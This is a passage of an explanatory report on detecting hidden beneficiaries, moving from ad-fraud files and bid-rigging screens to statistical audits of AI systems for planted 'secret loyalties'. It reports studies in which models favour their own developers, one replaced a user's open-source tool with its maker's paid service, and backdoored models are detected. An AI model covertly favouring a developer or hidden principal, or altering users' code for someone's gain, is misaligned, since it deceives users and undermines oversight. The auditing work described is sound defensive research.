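The number identifies an account with Google. DIRECT means the publisher controls the account itself, and RESELLER means it has authorised somebody else to sell the space, according to Google's *Declare authorized sellers*. The network posts a matching file, *sellers.json*, which links each account number to the company that receives the money. It also classifies that company as a publisher, an intermediary or both. Google's file lists Quora Inc as the publisher behind this account. A buyer can compare the two files before bidding.

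The files are fairly complete in form. *Adoption of Supply Chain Transparency Standards in Europe* (Wakefield, 2025), a study by the trade body IAB Europe, examined 2,054 European news publishers. At least 72.64% had an ads.txt file, and 99.83% of the lines in these files followed the required format. About 79% of the valid lines matched an entry in the relevant sellers.json file.

But a line can be false even if it is valid and matches an entry. *The Accountability Gap*, an unsigned analysis of data from March 2026, checked about 1.76 million DIRECT claims from 21,397 publishers. The networks' own files contradicted 29% of them by listing the account holder as an intermediary. Another 26% used account numbers that did not appear in the networks' files, perhaps because the publishers had never removed old entries. The remaining 45% were only plausible, because some of the accounts were at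 networks that had no file to check.

The analysis calls these claims forged, which goes further than the evidence. In nearly all the contradicted cases, at least six publishers listed the same account, and intermediaries give publishers ads.txt entries to copy. Advertisers pay more for space marked DIRECT, so the intermediaries have a motive to mislabel it, but many publishers may not know they are posting a false claim.

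Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, found 42,412 websites that listed the same account as DIRECT, meaning that they claimed to control it directly. The account belonged to the intermediary 33Across. They also found almost 15,000 *dark pools*, groups of websites with different owners that listed the same account as DIRECT. A piracy site in such a pool can collect money from advertisers that believe they are paying a respectable site. The researchers consider this count a minimum because they could identify the owners of only 3,981 websites. However, they compared the owners' names, so two subsidiaries of one company could count as unrelated.

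Two sites can have the same account number without sharing money. If a site copies a respectable publisher's number without permission, the network still pays that publisher. The site that copied it may only want to look trustworthy to other networks.

Google lets publishers keep their names and web addresses out of its sellers.json file, and according to *The Accountability Gap*, 71% of the file's entries omit them. Neither file shows how much anyone earned, so outsiders can use the files to look for links between companies but not to calculate abnormal gains.

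Telling networks about errors seems to help. Vekaria and colleagues notified 644 networks about dark pools, and 81.6% of those networks fixed pools in their own systems.

### Why the network can do this

ViceROI relies on the advertising network both paying publishers and seeing every click on its adverts. Click-spam earns a publisher nothing unless the network pays it, so the network knows who benefits from each suspicious click and can compare all its publishers without guessing which to suspect. Seeing clicks across all of them also lets it estimate what honest publishers earn. An advertiser can watch visitors more closely on its own site, but it can't tell whether they are also clicking on other companies' adverts. A company that runs an AI assistant may have equally complete logs of its answers, but those logs don't record who gained from each one.

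A publisher that profits from click fraud may still be innocent. Dave and colleagues infected a test computer with malware called ZeroAccess and saw it click on adverts on two sites that ViceROI had flagged, AffectSearch and Reeturn. The two sites had 36% of their users in common, which strongly suggested that both used the same network of infected computers. The researchers concluded that large operators were selling fake traffic to many customers. A publisher could buy visitors from such an operator in good faith, and its revenue per user would look as abnormal as a fraudster's. The click log would show the payment to the publisher, but the advertising network would need the publisher's contracts or messages to find out whether the publisher knew the traffic was fake.

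## How do authorities detect collusion among bidders for public contracts?

A public authority that wants a road resurfaced usually asks several firms for sealed bids and gives the contract to the lowest bidder. It knows who won and what it paid, much as an advertising network knows which publisher it paid for each click, but it doesn't know what the price would have been if the firms had competed. In *bid rigging*, the firms agree beforehand which of them will win, so that the winner can charge more. This can raise prices by 20% or more, according to *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026), a policy paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority.

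### How a ring shares its gains

Firms that have agreed to lose often submit *cover bids*, which are too high to win but make the contest look genuine. In 2023, the CMA fined ten construction firms more than £60 million over 19 demolition and asbestos-removal contracts. One firm had sent a rival its own pricing document and told it to "go some 8% to 10% above this". It told another rival to go 10% to 12% above.

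Firms that agree to lose need a reason to cooperate. In *bid rotation*, the members of the ring take turns winning. Other rings let each member keep its existing customers. Five of the demolition firms arranged for the winner to compensate the losers, in one instance with more than £500,000, and some firms used false invoices to hide this. A firm can therefore profit from a contract it lost, and an investigator with only a list of winners would miss that profit.

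Rotation also defeats the simplest kind of who-benefits analysis. Suppose four similar firms rotate twelve road contracts that would each cost £1 million under competition, and charge £1.2 million for each. Every firm wins three contracts and gains £600,000. An investigator who counted contracts would find no abnormal gain, because each firm would expect to win a quarter of them in an honest process too. The firms gain from the higher price, which is hard to measure because nobody has observed what each contract would have cost under competition.

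Collusion is rarely visible in a single tender. As the CMA points out, a cover bid can be complete, professional and carefully priced, and officials handling one contract may have no reason to suspect a connection between the bidders. An investigator who compares many tenders might notice that the same firms take turns winning, or that the losing bids are consistently strange. Most screens for bid rigging test for such patterns and don't try to estimate the price that competition would have produced.

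### The spread of the bids

An honest bidder starts from its own costs, which differ from its rivals', while a cover bidder only has to bid higher than the designated winner. *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels* (Huber and Imhof, 2019) examines four Swiss road-building cartels in which all the firms knew the winner's price before they bid. Their cover bids tended to cluster together, a safe distance above that price.

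One common screen is the *coefficient of variation*:

CV = s / m

where s is the standard deviation of all the bids in a tender and m is their mean. A low value means that the bids are close together. Another screen, the *relative distance*, compares the winner's lead with the spread of the losing bids:

RD = (b₂ − b₁) / s_L

where b₁ is the lowest bid, b₂ is the second lowest, and s_L is the standard deviation of the losing bids alone. Here are two invented tenders:

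| Bids | Winner's lead | Standard deviation of losing bids | Relative distance | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 110, 111, 112 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5.1% |
| 100, 103, 108, 115 | 3 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 6.2% |

The first tender looks much more like collusion, because the losing bids are very close to one another and far from the winning bid. The coefficient of variation is similar for both tenders, since the large gap between the winning bid and the others adds to the overall spread in the first. Investigators therefore have good reason to use several screens together.

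Huber and Imhof calculated these screens for 299 tenders from the cartel periods and 285 from the competitive periods that followed. The coefficient of variation averaged 3.4% under the cartels and 8.1% afterwards, while the average relative distance fell from 2.7 to 0.8. But the ranges overlapped, so a single odd tender is weak evidence. One rigged tender had a relative distance of only 0.1, and one competitive tender had a relative distance of 8.

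### Who wins the close contests

Investigators can also look at how the contracts are shared out, but firms may take turns winning, or keep winning from the same customers, without colluding. Turns can arise because a firm with a full order book may bid high, since extra work would cost it more, which lets firms with spare capacity win. The firm that won a contract last time may win it again because it has learned to do the job cheaply.

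An incumbent may win often because its costs are low rather than because it colludes. In *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022) separate the two explanations by looking only at near ties. A competing firm doesn't know exactly what its rivals will bid, so when its bid is almost equal to the best rival bid, it is about as likely to be just below as just above. Even an incumbent with low costs should therefore win only about half of its near ties. A ring that reserves contracts for incumbents has no reason to leave near ties to chance, so its incumbents can win more than half of them.

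The mathematics is short. Let D(b) be a firm's chance of winning with a bid of b. If the best rival bid falls within a small distance ε of b, the chance that the firm wins is

[D(b) − D(b + ε)] / [D(b − ε) − D(b + ε)]

If D falls smoothly as the bid rises, the range in the denominator is twice as wide as the range in the numerator, so the ratio approaches one half as ε shrinks. This holds for every firm, whatever its costs. The test then compares narrow losers with narrow winners:

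β = (average of x among narrow losers) − (average of x among narrow winners)

Here x could be a firm's backlog of work, or a variable that is 1 for incumbents and 0 for other firms. If 40% of narrow losers and 70% of narrow winners are incumbents, β is −0.3. Under competition, β should be close to zero.

Kawai and colleagues tried the test on auctions to supply milk to Ohio schools between 1980 and 1990. Three dairies around Cincinnati had agreed not to undercut the incumbent, according to testimony from their representatives. Only these dairies bid in 235 of the auctions, and none of them bid in another 3,267, which served as controls. Outside two years in which the cartel broke down, incumbents won 86% of the dairies' auctions. They won 81% of the controls, so the overall figures would have aroused little suspicion. But narrow winners in the dairies' auctions were 38 percentage points more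 likely than narrow losers to be incumbents. The difference in the controls was 7 points, which was not statistically significant.

The direction of the result is convincing, but its size is very uncertain. The standard error was 18 points, so the true difference could plausibly be from about 2 to 73 points. The difference fell to 31 points when the two breakdown years were included, and was no longer significant at the 5% level.

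They also applied the test to 11,207 construction auctions held by Japanese municipalities, in which no firm had been charged with collusion. Narrow winners were 18 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to be incumbents, and they had won less work in the previous 90 days. Because collusion raises prices, the researchers expected these differences to be larger among high bids. The difference in recent work appeared only among high bids. Contrary to the prediction, the difference in incumbency was smaller among high bids (26 points) than among low ones (32 points), though the estimate for low bids came from a small sample.

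An auditor could similarly ask an AI system to choose between suppliers of almost equal merit, but could not assume that an honest system would split its choices evenly. The winner of a near tie in an auction is random because the bidders can't see one another's bids. An AI model receives all the options at once and may break every tie the same way, as the models in Chu and Hou's skincare experiment did when they chose the only brand they recognised.

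### Missing bids

In many Japanese auctions there are strangely few near ties to test. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2018), in *Data Driven Regulation*, examined about 90,000 auctions for national construction projects from 2001 to 2006, and about 1,500 held by the city of Tsuchiura. For each bidder, they calculated

Δ = (own bid − lowest rival bid) / reserve price

where the reserve price is the most the buyer will pay. A negative Δ means the firm won. Plenty of firms won or lost by a few per cent, but very few did so by almost nothing, although the national auctions typically had ten bidders.

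Competing firms would not leave this gap. Suppose a firm wins with a bid of 90 and knows from experience that the next bid is rarely below 93. It could bid 92, win nearly as often and earn 2 more each time it won. A firm that cares only about its own profit would keep raising its bid until the added risk of losing offset the higher price. It would choose the bid b that maximises (b − c) × D(b), where c is its cost and D(b) is its chance of winning. Since c can't be negative, a 1% increase from the best bid must reduce the chance of winning by at least about 1%. In the Japanese data, the winners didn't raise their bids even though a small increase would barely have reduced their chance of winning.

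The argument assumes that winning one auction has no effect on a firm's later profits. A firm that expected a contract to bring useful experience might honestly accept a lower price.

The losing bids are odd too. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Supplement to “Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions”*, calculated that cutting a bid by 2% would have raised the average chance of winning from 10.8% to 33.2% in the national auctions, and from 16.3% to 56.9% in the municipal ones. A 2% cut that triples the chance of winning raises expected profit for any firm with a profit margin above 3% of its bid. Some losers may have had costs too high to profit from such a cut, so their bids are weaker evidence of collusion than the winners' bids.

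Chassang and colleagues considered whether the gap arose because firms rounded their bids. Rounding should leave a gap at every price level, but the gap almost vanished among bids below 80% of the reserve price. They also looked at suppliers of traffic signs, bridges, prestressed concrete and floodgates, four groups that the Japan Fair Trade Commission had investigated for collusion. The gap disappeared after the investigation began in every group except the concrete suppliers, and court documents show that those firms kept colluding for a time. The pattern faded when cheating became harder, as it did with the backdated stock options.

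It is less clear why a ring would leave a gap, since standard theories of collusion don't predict one. Chassang and colleagues suggest that the gap may prevent a small bidding mistake from giving the contract to the wrong member.

### Accuracy on known cartels

Huber and Imhof tested how well screens could identify rigged tenders in the Swiss data. They trained two machine-learning models on three-quarters of the 584 tenders, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different random splits. Both models classified 84% of tenders correctly. One missed 14% of the rigged tenders and wrongly flagged 18% of the competitive ones, while the other missed 17% and wrongly flagged 15%. When the researchers raised the predicted probability of collusion needed to flag a tender from 50% to 70%, false flags fell to about 10%, but the models missed about 30% of the rigged tenders.

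About half of those tenders were rigged, probably far more than in an ordinary market. If 50 tenders in 1,000 were rigged, the stricter rule would catch 35 of them and wrongly flag 95 others, so nearly three-quarters of the flags would be false. Huber and Imhof therefore recommend that the authority then check whether the flagged tenders involve the same group of firms or the same region. A ring's tenders should cluster in this way, while random errors would be scattered across firms.

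The Swiss test was also easier than real detection in two ways. Every bidder in the rigged tenders belonged to the cartel, and the models had already been trained on other tenders from the same cartels. Models trained and tested on different tenders from one cartel in Okinawa, Japan, did even better, with 88–97% correct in *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels*. Bidders outside the cartel make detection harder because their honest bids hide the clustering. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) reports that accuracy fell to 61–77% when researchers applied such methods to tenders in which only some bidders colluded.

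Imhof and colleagues tried to solve both problems by linking tenders that had similar bidders. The strength of a link depends on the number of firms that bid in both tenders, divided by the number that bid in either. If A, B, C and D bid in one tender and A, B, C and E in another, they share three of five bidders, which gives 0.6. The link is weaker if the tenders are far apart in time. The model combines the screens from linked tenders, so that one unusual tender matters less than a run of unusual tenders involving the same firms.

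They tested the model on whole markets that they had left out of its training. Its accuracy averaged 91% across eight markets in Switzerland and Okinawa, and 84% after they added markets in Brazil, Finland and Sweden. The 91% figure may overstate how well the model detects collusion. Japanese authorities officially established collusion in only one of the four Okinawan markets, and the evidence for the other three comes partly from an earlier screening model, so the figure may partly measure how closely the new model's results match the earlier model's.

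The model performed poorly on milk auctions in the United States, where rigging had hardly changed the distribution of bids. Kawai and colleagues likewise saw no obvious difference between the bid gaps in the Ohio dairies' auctions and those in the controls, and found the collusion only by checking who had won the near ties. The graph model's results were more reassuring in California, where it classified 94–99% of 1,245 tenders as competitive and no court had found collusion.

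Different screens can give conflicting results for the same firms. Chassang and colleagues calculated the relative distance in auctions entered by 60 of the most active Japanese bidders. It was above 1 in more than half of the auctions for all but one firm, so this screen would have made nearly all of them look somewhat suspicious. The screen's results had almost no correlation with their own estimates of how much of each firm's bidding was competitive. Either collusion was extremely common, or a threshold that works in Switzerland doesn't suit Japan.

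Estimates of how much collusion exists are therefore uncertain. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of Swiss railway contracts, classed between 2.6% and 10.9% of tenders as suspicious, depending on the method and threshold. The CMA describes a much larger study by Fazekas and colleagues, who tested their models on 73 known cartels in seven European countries and then applied the result to 3.3 million contracts. About a third showed patterns associated with collusion. The CMA assumed much lower rates of 2% and 5% when it estimated the cost of bid rigging in the UK. This seems sensible, because an unknown number of the flagged contracts must have involved no collusion.

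### From a flag to a case

Screens have nevertheless led to cases. The Swiss competition authority opened an investigation based partly on the relative-distance screen and eventually sanctioned eight firms, according to Chassang and colleagues. South Korea has run a screening system since 2006, which now collects data from 1,042 public buyers. The CMA reports that the system has helped identify ten cases in the past eight years, a modest number for a system of that size. Spain's authority reports that its models classify at least 90% of cases correctly. The CMA has tested its own tool with several government departments and says these pilots have begun to produce leads.

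The main obstacle in the UK is that the government publishes who won each contract but doesn't collect the losing bids centrally. Without those bids, nobody can calculate the relative distance or the coefficient of variation. Germany's economics ministry has also concluded that collusion can't be reliably detected from data on winners alone. In June 2026, it adopted a draft law that would let the competition authority screen procurement data without prior suspicion. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) addresses the possibility that cartels will respond to screening by making their bids look more competitive.

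Authorities need grounds to suspect particular firms before they can justify a dawn raid, as Imhof and colleagues note. A test that finds something wrong with a whole market rarely provides those grounds. Proof usually comes from the firms' own records. In the demolition case, the evidence included emails, text messages and a notebook that listed contractors beside the compensation they owed one another (Cardell, 2026, *Rigged bids, real costs*, CMA blog). Members of a ring have to communicate to make it work, so they tend to create such records. An employee who acted alone to plant a loyalty in an AI model might never need to tell anyone.

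## How can unusual benefit be measured in an AI system's outputs?

Regulators and advertising networks can start from a sum of money, such as a trading profit or the payment for a click. An AI system's outputs have no price or stated recipient, so an auditor has to define what counts as a benefit, preferably before reading any outputs. An auditor who reads them first can usually find some measure on which a suspected beneficiary does well.

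### What counts as a gain

The simplest gain is being named. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, defines a brand's inclusion rate for a question as

inclusion rate = answers that name the brand / all non-empty answers

Żatuchin, who also works for the brand-visibility firm Rankfor.AI, asked three AI systems 250 questions about five industries in February 2026 and again in September. The brands' average rates on the two dates had a rank correlation of 0.994, so the measure is very stable. But it counts a warning against a brand as a gain for that brand, so an auditor would want to measure recommendations separately.

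Being linked to is a separate benefit from being recommended. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) checked where AI search engines had found the brands they mentioned. In 36.2% of cases, the name appeared only on other companies' pages, so a brand can be recommended without receiving any visitors. If a system ranks its options, the auditor can also record each option's position.

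When a model writes software, a company can gain by having its service built into the code. This gain may last longer than a recommendation, because a program that calls a paid service can generate fees for as long as it runs. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, measured how often models replaced a service that the user's code already contained:

modification ratio = responses that replace the service / all responses

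The study began after one of its researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug, and the model replaced an open-source speech-recognition tool with Google's paid one. Across seven models, 11,582 of 571,057 responses (about 2%) replaced the user's service. A baseline is easier to set for replacements than for recommendations, because the user has already chosen a service and an honest assistant should rarely change it.

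Zhang and colleagues also calculated the *Gini index*, which measures how unevenly the models' choices were spread. With the providers sorted from least to most used, it is

G = [sum of (2i − n − 1) × xᵢ] / [n × sum of xᵢ]

where n is the number of providers and xᵢ is how often the models used provider i. If four providers appear 5, 5, 10 and 80 times, G is 230/400, or about 0.58. The result would be the same whichever provider had the 80, so the index can show that somebody gains a lot but can't identify the beneficiary.

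A party can also gain by being spared criticism. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models to discuss 206 negative news stories about AI companies. Other models scored each reply from 1 to 5 for tone, content and completeness. One Claude model declined to say whether a user should boycott its developer, Anthropic, because of the conflict of interest. That refusal is candid, but it also spares Anthropic an unfavourable answer, and an auditor who discarded refusals would miss this benefit.

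Errors can also benefit somebody, and their direction matters more than their number. Suppose an assistant that summarises bids for a buyer makes 40 pricing mistakes, and 30 of them make the same bidder look cheaper. If each mistake were equally likely to help or hurt that bidder, the chance of 30 or more helping it would be about 1 in 900.

For any measure, the auditor also has to decide who counts as the beneficiary. Monaco and colleagues merged different spellings and product lines by hand so that each brand had one total. An auditor looking for a principal would also need to find out who owns each brand, since a parent company with ten modestly favoured subsidiaries could gain more than any single brand.

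### Swapping the names

With a gain defined, the auditor needs a baseline. The tightest control comes from asking the same question twice and changing only the name:

abnormal gain = average of (outcome with the suspect's name − outcome with the control's name)

Monaco and colleagues gave four models 24 shopping questions, each with five product pages to rank, and changed the brand and product names on one page while keeping every other word the same. They also varied the order of the pages, because models may favour whatever comes first. The page ranked 3.21 on average under its real names and 3.65 under invented ones, so the real names raised it by 0.44 positions.

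This controls for the product's features, its price and the way the page is written. The result depends heavily on which brand serves as the control. When Monaco and colleagues kept the invented product name and changed only the brand, the product ranked 0.30 positions higher with the real brand than with an invented one. But it ranked only about 0.08 positions higher than with other real brands, a difference they could not distinguish from zero. Most of the advantage seems to have come from the models recognizing the brand at all. An auditor should therefore compare a suspected supplier with a real company of similar prominence, because a comparison with an invented one would mostly measure familiarity.

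A model can also recognise a company from the rest of the text after its name has been replaced. When Monaco and colleagues replaced all the names on a page and asked the models to guess the brand, the models were right 38% of the time. In this experiment, the pages that were easier to identify did not show a larger effect.

A name may also carry information that should change the answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. The question was about the whole industry, so the name should have been irrelevant, but some models treated the question as one about that company's prospects. Another question was harder to read that way. The user shared a tweet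 that criticised language models and tagged an AI company, then asked how likely it was that any company would use such models to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. Here too, the answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 favoured Anthropic.

Swaps can reveal favouritism in a model's choice of facts, even if all the facts are true. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user weighing a job offer asked for relevant research papers. One paper argues that employees can make a dull job more interesting, which is a reason to accept a less interesting offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when Anthropic was making the offer, and in 15% when Anthropic was the current employer.

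For a choice between two options, Betley and colleagues convert the result into a score:

bias = 2 × (p − 0.5)

where p is the fraction of answers that favour the suspect. Suppose a model follows a hidden preference in a fraction f of its answers and splits the rest evenly. Then p = f + (1 − f)/2, and the score equals f. A supplier that wins 55% of evenly matched contests has a score of 0.1, which is what would happen if the model favoured it deliberately in one answer out of ten.

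### Why equal merit is the most informative

Favouritism has most room to change a decision when nothing else settles it. A common model of choice shows by how much. Let d be the suspect's advantage in merit and f the strength of the favouritism, both on the same scale. The chance of choosing the suspect is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + f))

The table shows how the same small favouritism, f = 0.2, affects three contests. The last column gives the number of trials an auditor needs for an 80% chance of detecting it, calculated with the formula explained below.

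| Suspect's product | Chosen by an honest system | Chosen with favouritism | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to its rival (d = 0) | 50% | 55% | 620 |
| Better (d = 1.5) | 82% | 85% | 1,130 |
| Much better (d = 3) | 95.3% | 96.1% | 3,900 |

Testing the much better product takes about six times as many trials, because it would nearly always win anyway.

Real models can be more abrupt than this. In Chu and Hou's skincare experiments, a recognised brand won every contest between otherwise identical products. When product quality also varied, brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in rankings, compared with 82.4% for ratings, prices and reviews. Tests between equally good options therefore reveal accidental favouritism as readily as planted favouritism. This makes the win rate of a matched control in the same contests a safer baseline than the even split expected of near ties in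 procurement auctions.

Betley and colleagues used two tests that avoid some of this difficulty. In one, they told GPT-5.5 to choose at random between two leisure activities, which set the baseline at 50%. It still tended to pick activities it had rated highly in separate conversations, with a correlation of 0.82 between ratings and choices. Giving it a clock to use as a source of random numbers reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because it often chose which activity a number stood for after reading the number. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. An auditor could likewise ask for random choices between suppliers, and a real difference in quality would not justify a skewed result.

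The other test made the options equal in expected quality. The researchers had one model write four answers to each question, attached the names of four different models to them at random, and asked a coding agent to pick the best answer. An agent that ignored the labels would choose each one 25% of the time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose answers labelled as Claude Opus 3's 37% of the time and answers labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o's 26% of the time. The gap suggests a preference for Anthropic, but some of it may reflect assumptions about quality, because the agents also favoured the names of more capable models.

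### Comparing with other developers' models

Name swaps need prompts in which a name can be changed. For open questions, an auditor can put the same prompts to reference models and compare:

abnormal gain = suspect's share in the target's outputs − suspect's average share in the reference models' outputs

This controls for the questions and for any merit that all the models recognise. It doesn't control for ordinary differences between models, which can be large. Suppose the target recommends a supplier in 12% of answers, and three reference models do so in 9%, 10% and 11%. To judge whether 12% is unusual, the auditor can calculate

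t = (target − reference average) / [s × √(1 + 1/R)]

where s is the standard deviation of the reference models' shares and R is the number of reference models. Here t = 2 / (1 × 1.155), or about 1.7. If honest models' shares follow a normal distribution, a fourth honest model would be at least this far above the other three about 11% of the time. Collecting a million answers from each wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from having only three models to compare.

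The auditor can get more out of the same models by adding matched controls. The gain is then a difference between differences:

D = (target on suspect − target on controls) − (references on suspect − references on controls)

Finke and Casper used a regression version of this to find out whether models went easy on their own developers:

score = overall average + model + story + judge + prompt + θ × χ + error

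Here χ is +½ if the story is about the model's own developer and −½ otherwise, so θ measures how much more favourably a model treats its developer. The other terms adjust for some models being gentler, some stories more damning, some judges more lenient and some prompts more leading. To test whether θ could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the unexplained part of the scores a million times and recalculated θ each time. The largest estimate was 0.148, for xAI's models, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Chance would produce an estimate that large less than one time in a million. The researchers also checked whether the judges favoured their own developers and found no sign of it.

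Reference models are particularly useful for finding planted loyalties if those loyalties differ between developers. Banerjee argues that they probably would, because a principal has to install a secret loyalty, and a single principal is unlikely to have done so at every leading AI company. If one company's model secretly served somebody, its competitors' models should give noticeably different answers.

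Banerjee accepts two exceptions. One actor might compromise every company, or one company might pull so far ahead that no comparable model exists, which Banerjee considers more likely than not. The argument also assumes that a principal needs inside access to each developer. Someone who planted material on public websites might influence every model trained on those pages, and a developer that trained its model on a rival's outputs might copy a loyalty without knowing it.

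Disagreement between models is weak evidence of loyalty because it is common. In Żatuchin's study, the brand named most often was the same for all three systems on only 57.2% of questions in February and 60.8% in September. One system searched the web for every answer while the others answered without searching, which probably accounts for some of the disagreement, so an auditor should give the target and reference models the same tools.

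When models do agree, they may share a mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more. If R models have errors with correlation r, averaging them is worth

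R / (1 + (R − 1) × r)

independent models. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, so they add little to what one would reveal about the right answer. This matters less for detecting a planted loyalty. There the auditor wants to know how the target would have behaved without the loyalty, and models that make the same mistakes are a good guide to that.

The ideal reference would be a clean copy of the target. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this with image classifiers in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*. In their scenario, a consumer-protection authority hires a company to train a model on data that the authority supplies. The authority also trains fewer than 30 models of its own from the same data and instructions, some clean and some with hidden behaviour. It then calculates how far the company's model is from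 each clean one and takes the median. The best version of their method often separated clean models from corrupted ones completely. Doing the same for a large commercial chatbot would mean repeating its training many times with data that developers rarely share, though a developer might be able to do it for the final stages of training.

### Comparing with an outside benchmark

A bias that every model shares will not show up against reference models. To find it, an auditor can compare logged outputs with something outside AI, such as market share:

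abnormal gain = share of outputs − share in the benchmark

Zhang and colleagues cite a report that Microsoft's Azure had 23% of the cloud market, but only 2% of the cloud-hosting code in their tests used it. This gap of −21 percentage points is a loss for Microsoft and a combined gain for its rivals, so an auditor who looked only for unusual winners might miss it.

The comparison doesn't control for merit or what users asked. The market-share figure covers all kinds of customers, while the researchers' prompts asked for Python code that used open-source services. Azure's customers may want other things. Amazon's share of the code, more than 30%, was close to its 32% share of the market, but that could be a coincidence.

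A regression can turn a benchmark into a prediction for each brand. Monaco and colleagues related the percentage of answers mentioning a brand to its popularity, which they measured by v, the number of monthly Google searches for its name in Italy:

expected mention rate = a + b × log₁₀(1 + v)

When the engines searched the web, b was 0.89, so a brand with ten times as many searches appeared in about 0.9 more answers per hundred. Monaco and colleagues set out to measure that slope, but an auditor could use the line as a baseline and look for brands far above it. If brands with 1,000 searches appear in 1% of answers, those with 100,000 should appear in about 2.8%. One that appeared in 5% would have an abnormal gain of 2.2 points. Many innocent brands would also lie far from the line, because popularity can't explain most of the variation in mentions. The rank correlation between popularity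 and mentions was never above 0.47 in any combination of engine, industry and search setting.

### What a long candidate list costs

An auditor who tests 25 innocent candidates at the usual 5% level has a 72% chance of flagging at least one of them, if the tests are independent. With 2,000 candidates, the auditor should expect about 100 false flags. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false flag at or below 5%, but flagging a candidate then takes stronger evidence.

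Suppose the auditor repeatedly asks a model to choose between a candidate and an equally good control, and an honest model would choose the candidate half the time. The number of trials needed to detect a higher rate is

n = [z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the honest rate, 0.5, and p₁ is the rate to be detected, 0.55. The choice of z₁ depends on how small the risk of a false flag must be. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a candidate whose true rate is 55%. For a single candidate, z₁ is 1.64 and the formula gives (0.822 + 0.419)² / 0.0025, or about 620. The longer lists below are two estimates of how many possible principals would be worth testing.

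| Candidates | Error allowed per test | z₁ | Trials per candidate | Total with separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 | 620 | 620 |
| 25 | 0.2% | 2.88 | 1,380 | about 35,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.0025% | 4.06 | 2,400 | about 4.8 million |

With the correction, going from 25 candidates to 2,000 raises the trials per candidate by only about 70%. The total grows much more because every candidate needs its own prompts. A well-funded auditor may still be able to afford 4.8 million trials. Zhang and colleagues spent a little over $5,000 on about 611,000 responses. At that price, the shorter list would cost about $300 and the longer one about $40,000. Newer models that reason at length before answering could cost far more.

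An auditor could reduce the total from 4.8 million trials to about 1.4 million by testing in two rounds. The first round would give all 2,000 candidates 620 trials each at the 5% level, and the second would retest the hundred or so that passed, with new prompts and a corrected threshold. But a real principal would have to pass both rounds, so the chance of catching one would fall from 80% to about 64%.

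An auditor can save even more by scoring every candidate from the same outputs. Monaco and colleagues measured 1,176 brands using one set of 19,200 answers. But when many candidates share the answers, each has a low baseline, and small changes are hard to detect. With 2,000 candidates, if an honest system would mention a brand 1% of the time, detecting a doubling to 2% takes roughly 3,000 answers. Detecting a rise to 1.1%, the same relative increase as from 50% to 55%, takes about 240,000. The method also works only for candidates who would naturally come up in the answers. Questions about car insurance can test hundreds of insurers at once but are unlikely to reveal loyalty to a military general.

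All these figures assume that the trials are independent. Asking one question 20 times gives less information than asking 20 different questions, because a model may favour a supplier for some reason peculiar to that question. The usual adjustment multiplies the number of trials by

1 + (k − 1) × r

where k is the number of repeats per question and r is the correlation between answers to the same question. With 20 repeats and a correlation of 0.2, the 620 trials become about 3,000. Monaco and colleagues collected 38,400 rankings in their name-swap experiment but used only 24 questions, and they treated the question as the unit when they calculated the uncertainty. Their estimate of 0.44 positions therefore has a wide 95% interval, from 0.23 to 0.69.

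The number of trials needed also depends on how many tests the auditor runs on each candidate. Checking 25 candidates for five kinds of gain takes 125 tests, which raises the requirement to about 1,760 trials for each.

### Accepting some false flags

Bonferroni tries to prevent even one false flag. An auditor who plans to investigate every flag anyway may prefer to control the *false-discovery rate*, the expected proportion of flags that are false. The standard method is the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*:

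1. Calculate a p-value for each of the m candidates. This is the probability that chance alone would produce a gain at least as large as the one observed.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the last one in the list that is no greater than (its position / m) × q, where q is the false-discovery rate the auditor will accept.
4. Flag that candidate and all those before it.

Suppose there are 25 candidates and q is 5%. The four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.007, and the rest are all above 0.05. The limits for the first four positions are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008, so the procedure flags all four. Bonferroni would apply the 0.002 limit to every candidate and flag only the first. Finke and Casper used Holm's method, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni because it relaxes the limit after each candidate it flags. It would also flag only the first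 candidate here.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure helps most when many candidates have real gains. Monaco and colleagues used it to test whether popular brands received more mentions in 24 combinations of engine, industry and search setting, and 23 of the results were significant. A search for a secret loyalty is likely to have far fewer real gains to find, perhaps one principal among hundreds of candidates. If only one candidate has a small p-value, its limit is q/m, the same as Bonferroni's, so the procedure is no better than Bonferroni's at detecting that candidate.

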